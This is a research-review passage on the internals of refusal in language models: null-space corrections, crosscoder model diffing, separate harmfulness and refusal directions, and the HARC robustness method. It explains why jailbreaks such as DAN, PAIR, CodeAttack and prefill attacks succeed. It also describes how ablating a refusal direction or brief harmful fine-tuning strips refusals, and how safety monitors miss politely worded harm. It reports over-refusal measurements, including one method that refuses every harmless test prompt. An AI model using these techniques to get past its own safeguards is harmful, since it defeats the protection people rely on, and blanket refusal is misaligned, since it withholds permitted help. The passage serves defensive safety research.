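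Branching grammar rules with fixed probabilities generate the text. Each task token stands for a function that replaces each symbol with another, and a correct answer applies two of these functions in turn. Jain and colleagues divided the branches at one level of the grammar into a mostly safe group and a mostly unsafe group, and gave each group its own list of unsafe tasks. Some tasks are therefore safe with one text and unsafe with another, so the model has to use both the task and the text to tell whether a request is safe.

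They trained a small transformer on this language and taught it to follow instructions. For safety training, they then trained it to answer safe inputs normally and to output a single "null" token for unsafe ones. They compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one, and with a form of unlearning that directly penalises the unsafe output.

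In the first matrix of the MLP blocks in the last two layers, safety training changed the weights only slightly. The change, ΔW = W_after − W_before, responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce.

Suppose that before safety training, a weight matrix keeps the first of two numbers and sets the second to zero. A safe input (3, 0) and an unsafe input (3, 4) then both come out as (3, 0), so later layers receive the same values for both. If safety training adds a correction that passes the second number through, the safe input still comes out as (3, 0), but the unsafe one comes out as (3, 4), and later layers can process the two differently. Jain and colleagues describe this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights. This is the null space of the transposed matrix, so unsafe inputs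 gain a component that the original matrix did not supply, rather than being mapped to zero.

As a result, safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters. For an activation a, and for the average activations μ_S on safe inputs and μ_U on unsafe ones, Jain and colleagues computed

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

which is positive when a lies nearer the safe average. The gap in τ between the two kinds of input was clearest in deeper layers, and was wider after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. The unsafe cluster also stretched out along one line, which came to hold about 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the corresponding line in the safe cluster. Labunets's argument would predict some of this, because every refusal in the artificial language is the same token. Jain and colleagues chose a single token because real refusals vary little, but the choice may exaggerate how concentrated refusal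 is in real models.

The main causal evidence comes from scaling ΔW, the weight change that safety training makes. When the weights are set to W_before + αΔW, raising α from 0 to 1 moves the model gradually from its old state to its new one, and the clusters separate. Raising α above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its answers to safe inputs. Enlarging the change that ordinary safety training makes can therefore make a model harder to attack, even with no attacks in the training data.

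### Why jailbreaks land near the safe cluster

Jain and colleagues then attacked their safety-trained models in four ways. The mixed-task attack paired an unsafe task with a safe one. The mixed-text attack drew its text from a part of the grammar that safe and unsafe branches share. A third attack used a task token that does the same thing as a familiar one but never appeared in safety training, much as a user might make a harmful request in a language the safety data did not cover. A fourth added numerical vectors to the input and optimised them against the model. After DPO, the mixed-task attack succeeded 31.5% of the time and the mixed-text attack 97.2%.

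Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and stronger attacks produced closer ones. In the two-number example, a successful jailbreak would be represented as something like (3, 0.5). The correction adds only 0.5, so the output lies near the safe (3, 0) and the model does not refuse. The weights from before safety training still carry out the task. On this account, the attack works because the correction depends on certain features of the unsafe inputs covered in safety training, and the rewritten request lacks those features.

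Two details of the experiment weaken the cluster evidence. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks. They also averaged the activations over output positions, so a model answering a harmful request will resemble one answering a safe request, whether or not it detected the harm. The measurements of ΔW are more convincing because they come from the last input position, before the model has produced any output. ΔW barely responded to the successful attacks there either, but this weak response can't rule out that the model detects the harm elsewhere and fails to act on it.

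Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and found similar clusters. They compared the pretrained models with Meta's chat models, so the difference includes the effects of all the training that produced the chat models, not just safety training. The small transformer isolates the effects of safety training better because it received instruction training first and safety training second.

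No one seems to have directly replicated the null-space result. Related work has made it less plausible that safety is a separate module in the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites studies that located sparse sets of parameters whose removal weakens a model's safety. Freezing those parameters did not keep the model safe during later fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because a correction that leaves the old weights in place can lose its effect when other parts of the network change.

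### Finding new features with crosscoders

Jain and colleagues could examine weights directly because they knew what distinguished their inputs. In a real chat model, researchers don't know in advance what training has changed. A crosscoder is a tool for finding out. It breaks the activations of two models down into features together, as a sparse autoencoder does for one. For an input x, the crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths f_j(x) from both models' activations, most of them zero, and uses it to reconstruct each model's activation:

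h_base ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j(base) + b(base)

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j(chat) + b(chat)

The strengths are common to both models, but each feature j has its own vector d_j in each. If a feature's vector has length zero in the base model and a substantial length in the chat model, it looks like something that chat training introduced. The usual index is

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j(chat)‖ − ‖d_j(base)‖) / max(‖d_j(chat)‖, ‖d_j(base)‖))

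A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, and values above 0.9 count as "chat-only".

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are not new. The original crosscoder keeps its feature strengths sparse with an L1 penalty, which for each feature is its strength times the combined length of its two vectors. This penalty can create false chat-only features in two ways.

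The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a true length of 5 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, which gives Δ = 0.8. If the penalty has weight 4, the crosscoder learns the length d that minimises (c − d)² + 4d, where c is the true length. This is c − 2, or zero if that is negative. The lengths become 3 and 0, so Δ rises to 1 and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. Its contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

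The second is decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 3. One shared feature adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty per unit of strength. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

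Their correction has two parts. The first, Latent Scaling, checks an existing crosscoder. For a feature that appears chat-only, it finds the multiple β of that feature that best explains the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. The ratio β(base)/β(chat) is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is shared. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's error and on its reconstruction shows whether shrinkage or decoupling made a shared feature look chat-only.

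The other part changes the training by using a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. Short vectors no longer shrink to zero, and using two features where one would do now takes up two of the limited places.

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the Latent Scaling check, while most of BatchTopK's passed. To test whether the features mattered, they added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap near the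 start of a reply, and the less specific half closed 6%. With L1, ranking features by Δ did not pick out the important ones.

### The refusal features that remain

Several of the features that remain after the correction concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes about groups of people and stays at zero for a question about building a bomb. A third detects refusals, and others respond to related matters such as false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. A single refusal direction, which averages over all harmful prompts, would blend these triggers. If robustness training changed the response to only one kind of harm, the change could be hard to see in that average.

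About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the fixed tokens of the chat template. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone, they recovered at least as much chat behaviour as by adding the more chat-specific half of the features. This supports the usual practice of measuring refusal at the end of the template, but the practice has a limit, because a substantial part of the difference between the models remained.

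These results come from one layer of a small model, and the causal test measured large groups of features together, so it does not isolate the effect of the refusal features. The crosscoder's errors also contained a good deal of chat behaviour. Over full replies, substituting the chat model's error term worked slightly better than substituting all the learned features. The most serious limitation for studying reuse is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. A refusal feature could therefore pass every test of being specific to the chat model and still have developed from a feature in the base model.

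### Narrow fine-tuning and the missing comparison

Robustness training changes a model less broadly than chat training does, and this creates another problem for crosscoders. A crosscoder earns most of its accuracy by reconstructing features that are common in both models, so it spends its limited places on those and may miss a rare feature that only one model has. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They add a loss that rewards these features for predicting the difference between the two activations:

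L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_start) − (D_tuned − D_start) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and D_start and D_tuned hold their vectors in the two models. Shared features can't contribute to this prediction. Some of the training text pairs the same prompts with replies from each model, which brings out small differences in the models' behavior.

They tested the method on ten "model organisms", models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found a feature that controlled the peculiarity in all ten, while the best of the other crosscoders did so in six. When they compared a model with an identical copy, the relative lengths of the two vectors stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method did not find differences where there were none.

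Kassem and colleagues found separate features for harmful behaviour and refusal in the organisms that had learned to give bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, and had become harmful more generally. Adding the refusal feature made the fine-tuned model refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. Adding it to the starting model also caused refusals. The starting models in this group include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses some requests, so the feature probably reflects an existing mechanism that fine-tuning adjusted. Robustness training might adjust the same mechanism in the opposite direction.

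Nobody seems to have used a crosscoder to compare a robustness-trained model with a matched control. Crosscoders can compare models that differ much more than these would. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different developers. But such models differ in architecture, data and every stage of training, so any of these differences could explain a refusal feature that appears in only one of them.

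The missing experiment would compare a robustness-trained model with a control that had the same training without the attacks. A second control, trained with a different random seed, would show how many differences arise by chance. Researchers could then ablate any feature found only in the robustness-trained model and check whether the model loses its resistance to attacks but still answers harmless prompts normally.

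## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When Jain and colleagues attacked their safety-trained transformers, the weights that safety training had changed barely responded to successful attacks. The models might have missed the harm, or they might have detected it through other weights and complied anyway. Robustness training has to teach the model to recognise harm in the first case and strengthen the link between recognition and refusal in the second.

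### Two token positions and two directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for recognition of harm at the last token of the user's instruction and for refusal at the last template token, just before the reply. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens after the instruction. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

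At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then examined the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions it answered and harmless ones it refused. For an activation h, one version of their score is

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

where each μ is a group average. A high score places the activation nearer the refused harmful instructions. At the end of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness: a harmful instruction that the model answered still scored like a harmful one. At the last template token they grouped by behaviour, so the same instruction now scored like the harmless ones that the model answered.

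This grouping has other possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues note that the template token might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly for the instructions the model mishandles. At the earlier position, the activations might group by topic rather than by harmfulness, because harmful instructions share topics and vocabulary whether or not the model refuses them.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the end of the instruction. Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction with the same formula, but at a later token. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them.

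### A question that reverses the usual words

Zhao and colleagues separated the two directions by asking the model whether a user's instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer with an agreeable word ("Certainly") if the instruction could cause harm and a word of refusal ("No") otherwise.

For a harmless instruction, models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. For a harmful instruction, models normally answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

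The change to "Certainly" is the best evidence, because a direction that only promoted words of refusal would not have produced it. The unchanged "No" is weak evidence, since the refusal direction pushes towards that word anyway. The harmful case is more useful, because a direction that represented harmfulness should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed it to a denial of harm. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the work, one of its authors accepted that this direction may elicit the wording of a refusal rather than a decision to refuse. That would fit Labunets's account, in which the direction comes partly from the repeated opening words of refusals in the training data.

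The result may not hold for every model. In a version of the test from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. It reversed none of Llama's answers in a repeat that matched the size of the disturbance and added random directions for comparison.

### Complying while the harm stays readable

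Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal score fell overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds of attack. They turned this internal harmfulness score into a classifier, Latent Guard, and tested it on persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, managed 17.8%.

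They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which is roughly robustness training in reverse. This changed the models' replies but had little effect on the harmfulness score. If training towards refusal works the same way, it could strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing without improving recognition, but the reverse case alone is not enough to establish this.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found a similar pattern in attacks spread over several turns. Harmfulness was easier to read than refusal-related information in most settings, and it usually became easier to read as the conversation went on. This makes it more plausible that Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-turn probes missed a signal.

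A measurement of "harm" inside a model may also pick up blunt wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests this in Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Without intervention, the guard flagged 26% of a set of harmful requests. Adding the average shift in activations from less to more explicit wording raised this to 91%, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 26% to 28%. A direction fitted only to harmless prompts of varying explicitness raised it to 70% at the same strength. This is one intervention on one guard, but it shows how a politely worded request could get a lower harmfulness score than a blunt one with the same intent.

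Even a genuine harm signal may not be enough to restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and finds that the harm direction is useful for monitoring these attacks but not for stopping them. Replacing the whole activation restored refusal in every case, but so did using an activation from a benign prompt, which means the replacement was just disrupting the attack. Restoring only the part along the harm direction did better than restoring the part along a random direction, by 34 and 17 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding the harm direction during the attack did not selectively restore refusal at any of the 12 combinations of layer and strength tested.

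### How much of the available information refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson asked what information the refusal decision depends on, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers release checkpoints from training. The study began with a small set of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. These directions formed early in pretraining. By step 1,000, their cosine similarity with the fully pretrained version was 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there.

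The refusal direction, by contrast, had no close counterpart in the base model. The nearest equivalent had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final direction, about twice what a matched random direction would give. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that a base model's refusal direction has little effect in the chat model.

The causal test used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as embezzling an employer's funds and managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request of a pair into the other, first in full and then only along the k strongest moral directions. The measure was

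R(k) = (effect of copying k directions) / (effect of copying everything)

computed once for the model's refusal direction and once for a direction that tracks its moral judgments.

| Moral directions copied | R(k) for moral judgment | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgment used more of the information as more directions became available, but refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal. Refusal in this model therefore appears to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to use little of the wider moral information behind its judgments.

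The evidence for this contrast is suggestive at best. The 95% confidence interval for the main difference between judgment and refusal was −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The test also measured movement along the refusal direction, not actual refusals. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so it is an awkward model for studying refusal.

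Other models behaved differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on the moral directions about as much as judgment did (0.85 and 0.79), and the harmfulness direction alone accounted for 0.59. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than the harmfulness direction, but 19 pairs were too few to measure how much more.

Removing a single direction also affected the models differently. Editing the refusal direction out of the weights cut refusals from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen. In Llama, it cut refusals only from 90% to 47.5%, and its accuracy on moral judgments fell from 75% to 60%. The effect also depended on the type of ablation. When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the direction from the output of one layer in OLMo-3, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, 33 of them from complying to refusing.

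Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusal from GPT-OSS-20B and kept its text coherent. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and one taken from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. A direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

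One possible reason is that the model's decision can still change during its reasoning. When the experimenter inserted reasoning in favour of refusal, the model refused all seven of the benign requests tested. Inserting reasoning in favour of compliance made it answer six of ten harmful requests that it normally refused, and five of ten in a repeat. These samples are tiny, and the failed ablations don't show that robustness training made refusal more distributed within the model, because there was no version of GPT-OSS without such training for comparison.

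### Where three attacks fall

Attacks can exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing in several ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) mapped three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by measuring activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions. DAN asks the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, PAIR uses another language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

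In Llama, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and moved apart in layers 20 to 28. At layer 27, the successful attacks fell in different places:

| Prompts | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Below harmless prompts | Raised |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low |

DAN fits the pattern described by Zhao and colleagues, in which the model detects harm but doesn't refuse. CodeAttack seems to work because the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful. PAIR is harder to explain, because Chua and colleagues argue that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but PAIR prompts raised it in Llama and the model still complied. Refusal must therefore depend on something besides the refusal direction they measured, perhaps the harmfulness signal or a direction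 they didn't measure. The regions were also less distinct in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR scored moderately to highly on both the harmfulness and refusal directions.

Chua and colleagues then looked for the same signals while the model was writing its answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and defined two new directions, each scaled to length 1:

v_harm(reply) = mean(h | harmful reply) − mean(h | benign reply)

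v_ref(reply) = mean(h | refusal) − mean(h | harmful reply)

Chua and colleagues ablated the original refusal direction to obtain the harmful replies. Replies to DAN and PAIR scored highly on both new directions, close to those for plain harmful requests. In Qwen and Llama, replies to CodeAttack scored well below the others but above benign text. They conclude that a model can miss harm in the prompt and recognise it in its own output only when it is too late to change the response.

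That conclusion goes a little beyond the measurements. Harmful and benign replies are about different subjects, so a direction that separates them may partly track subject matter. When comparing attacks, Chua and colleagues measured each one at the reply token where its signal peaked, which favours high scores. They also didn't alter these reply directions to see whether the model would stop, so although the signal is present during generation, its role in the model's decisions remains unclear.

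### Training both signals to rise together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes a model so that harmful content raises both signals. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction. Let p_ref be the equivalent for the last template token and the refusal direction. The loss for a harmful prompt is

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

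with a margin m of 0.5. This is a hinge loss, meaning that each term falls to zero once its signal reaches the margin. Suppose a harmful prompt has p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1. Its loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and most of that comes from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts the loss penalises any positive signal:

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The same losses apply to replies, using the two reply directions. Training also rewards explicit refusals of harmful requests. Another term, with ten times the weight, keeps the model's word predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

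Despite the method's name, neither term of the loss makes one signal depend on the other, because each contains only one signal. A model could therefore satisfy both terms with separate mechanisms that happen to respond to the same training prompts. Chua and colleagues expect that either signal will be enough to cause a refusal after training, which the loss allows but doesn't require.

Training applies these losses in up to four layers. Chua and colleagues chose layers where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct and where each concept has a similar direction in prompts and replies. These were layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. Because training shifts the activations, they recomputed the directions every 200 steps and blended them with the old ones.

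After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers. In Llama, the similarity peaked at layer 27 and stayed raised in layers 29 to 31, which receive the trained layers' output. Earlier layers changed little. DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, and their replies joined other harmful replies along a single line on which the harmfulness and refusal signals rose together. CodeAttack prompts and replies stayed near the harmless examples.

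Some of this was bound to happen, since the loss directly rewards larger projections on harmful prompts. The shift in DAN and PAIR prompts is more informative because it suggests the change carried over to rewritten requests. It doesn't show that either direction now triggers refusal independently. If the two have merged into one, an attacker might be able to suppress both at once. Chua and colleagues did not ablate each direction in the trained model, which would have tested this.

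### Results against other methods

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on PAIR, CodeAttack and two further attacks, PAP, which uses persuasion, and DeepInception, which nests a request inside fictional scenes. The ASR they report isn't the usual share of successful attacks. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully), and the reported figure is

(mean rating − 1) / 4

A figure of 0.25 could mean that the model complied fully in a quarter of its replies and declined in the rest, or that it gave general information with a warning in every reply.

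The comparison includes ordinary SFT on the same data, DPO and circuit breakers. RepBend is another method that reshapes activations during training, while CAST adds a refusal vector when the model runs. CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures refusals of requests the model should answer, and the last column averages five capability benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Mean ASR | CodeAttack | DeepInception | PAP | PAIR | CoCoNot refusals | XSTest refusals | Capability |
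|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.245 | 0.655 | 0.470 | 0.074 | 0.109 | 0.668 |
| SFT | 0.157 | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.647 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.221 | 0.488 | 0.645 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.551 |
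| CAST | 0.355 | 0.343 | 0.215 | 0.488 | 0.373 | 0.262 | 0.283 | 0.559 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.035 | 0.670 |
| HARC + DPO | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.195 | 0.100 | 0.660 |

And for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Method | Mean ASR | CodeAttack | DeepInception | PAP | PAIR | CoCoNot refusals | XSTest refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
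| Original model | 0.632 | 0.417 | 0.637 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| SFT | 0.257 | 0.505 | 0.090 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.324 | 0.397 | 0.157 | 0.397 | 0.345 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.647 | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.589 | 0.402 | 0.570 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
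| HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.717 |
| HARC + DPO | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.350 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.711 |

HARC cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. Refusals on XSTest fell in both models, so blanket refusal can't explain the drop in ASR. Blanket refusal does explain much of RepBend's low ASR, since RepBend refused every harmless XSTest prompt in Qwen. HARC's advantage over circuit breakers was small in Llama and large in Qwen, where Chua and colleagues had trouble training circuit breakers well. Adding DPO to HARC helped in Llama but nearly doubled the mean ASR in Qwen, so the best combination for one model may not suit another.

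In larger models, HARC reduced the mean attack success rate from 0.618 to 0.064 (Llama-3.1-70B) and from 0.523 to 0.148 (Qwen-2.5-72B). Over-refusal rose in these models instead of falling. On CoCoNot, it increased from 0.020 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.027 to 0.148 for Qwen.

A second experiment comes close to the matched control that most studies lack. Chua and colleagues trained models on the same data and added the parts of the loss in stages. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack.

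| Training | Llama mean ASR | Llama CodeAttack | Llama XSTest | Qwen mean ASR | Qwen CodeAttack | Qwen XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.417 | 0.091 |
| Refusals only (SFT) | 0.180 | 0.455 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.505 | 0.339 |
| Refusals + KL | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.096 |
| With prompt losses | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.270 | 0.057 |
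| With reply losses | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.104 |
| With both | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.340 | 0.026 |

Refusal training and the KL term accounted for more than half of the reduction in Llama's mean attack success rate. Adding the hinge losses roughly halved the remaining attack success rate in both models, which is good evidence that they had a separate effect. However, most of the improvement in over-refusal compared with SFT came from the KL term.

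### Why CodeAttack still works

HARC reduced the attack success rate much less for CodeAttack than for the other attacks on average, which its overall average doesn't show. The mean rate for the other attacks fell from 0.457 to 0.027 in Llama and from 0.704 to 0.063 in Qwen. The rate for CodeAttack fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen.

Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that HARC amplifies an existing harm signal and cannot create one. They add that the loss produces almost no gradient for CodeAttack because its activations are nearly at right angles to both directions. The mathematics points the other way. For an activation h with cosine similarity p to a fixed direction, the gradient of p with respect to h has length

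√(1 − p²) / ‖h‖

This is greatest when p is zero. If CodeAttack prompts had been in the training data, the loss would have pushed hard on their activations.

A better explanation is that training probably never acted on prompts like these. Its harmful examples came from the circuit-breaker training set, which contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts. A model can reduce the loss on such examples by learning to amplify whatever harm signal is already there. If it learns to triple the signal, a persona attack with p_harm = 0.2 rises to 0.6 and passes the margin of 0.5, but a code-based attack with p_harm = 0.02 rises only to 0.06. Amplification therefore does almost nothing unless the original model already partly recognises the request as harmful. Jain and colleagues' safety correction failed in much the same way.

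The results for replies fit this explanation less well. CodeAttack replies carried a moderate harm signal before training, so one might expect the reply losses to amplify it. Training on replies alone gave Llama its lowest CodeAttack score among the variants, 0.220, but training on prompts alone worked better in Qwen. In both models, the full method did worse on CodeAttack than training on prompts or replies alone.

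The size of the effect also depends on the choice of control. Ordinary refusal training made CodeAttack more successful than against the original models. Compared with the control that had refusals and the KL term, the hinge losses lowered CodeAttack's ASR from 0.390 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.490 to 0.340 in Qwen. These reductions are larger than those measured against the original models because part of each only reversed the increase caused by the rest of the training.

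Chua and colleagues propose including such attacks when computing the directions. A single average may still be too coarse, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more with the kind of harm than refusal directions do.

### How easily the change comes undone

An attacker who can fine-tune the model can quickly reverse HARC. In Llama, about 160 harmful examples returned the attack success rate to its original level, about as many as were needed to undo ordinary SFT. Circuit breakers partially resisted until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to HARC's narrow target, since the attacker has to disturb only a few directions. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests that the harm signal might survive such an attack while its link to refusal breaks. Measuring the harm and refusal signals in the HARC model after the 160 examples would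 show whether this happened.

An attacker without access to the weights would have to find better prompts. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. They used 100 prompts per attack from sets that other researchers had released. PAIR normally revises its prompts in response to the model it is attacking, so it may have scored low against HARC partly because the prompts were written for other models.

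## Whether refusal becomes concentrated or redundant

HARC's narrow target may explain why harmful fine-tuning undid its effects so quickly. Any robustness training that concentrates refusal in fewer directions could have the same weakness. Training might instead give the model redundant mechanisms for refusal.

Researchers have argued that refusal is concentrated or redundant using three methods. They measure how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies along a few directions, count the directions that can switch refusal on or off, or remove a direction and see whether the model still refuses. Only the removal method directly tests redundancy, and a model can look concentrated by one method and redundant by another.

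### Variance, control and survival

To measure concentration, researchers pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract the activations within each pair, and stack the differences as rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into perpendicular components, ordered by size. If σ_k is the k-th singular value, the share of component k (usually called its explained variance) is

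share_k = σ_k² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The stable rank that Labunets uses is 1 divided by the first share.

A small example shows that this share is only loosely related to refusal. In each of three models, harmless prompts are at (0, 0) and harmful prompts average (4, 4), so the difference in means lies along the diagonal. Ablating that direction moves (4, 4) to (0, 0), (6, 2) to (2, −2), and (2, 6) to (−2, 2).

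| Model | Harmful prompts | Refuses when | First component's share | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | All at (4, 4) | Either number exceeds 1 | 100% | Complies |
| G | Half at (6, 2), half at (2, 6) | Either number exceeds 1 | 80% | Refuses |
| H | Half at (6, 2), half at (2, 6) | The sum exceeds 2 | 80% | Complies |

Adding 4 to either number makes all three models refuse a harmless prompt, so counting the directions that trigger refusal doesn't distinguish them. G and H have identical activations and identical shares, but only G still refuses after the ablation. F uses the same rule as G and would still refuse if it lost either number alone. F complies after the ablation because the diagonal runs through both numbers, so ablating the diagonal disables both routes. A real refusal direction is also an average, and ablating it may disable several mechanisms that respond together.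 It can therefore be harder for a model to keep refusing after that ablation than after losing one mechanism.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for as many controlling directions as they could find. They did not average activations but optimised a direction by gradient descent, so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. A further loss kept the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged under ablation. They then extended the search to whole cones of directions,

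r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

A large cone gives an attacker many single directions to choose from, because the search selects directions whose removal, one at a time, is enough to stop refusals. This is closer to the opposite of redundancy. Perpendicular directions are also not necessarily separate mechanisms, since Wollschläger and colleagues show that ablating one can change how later layers express another.

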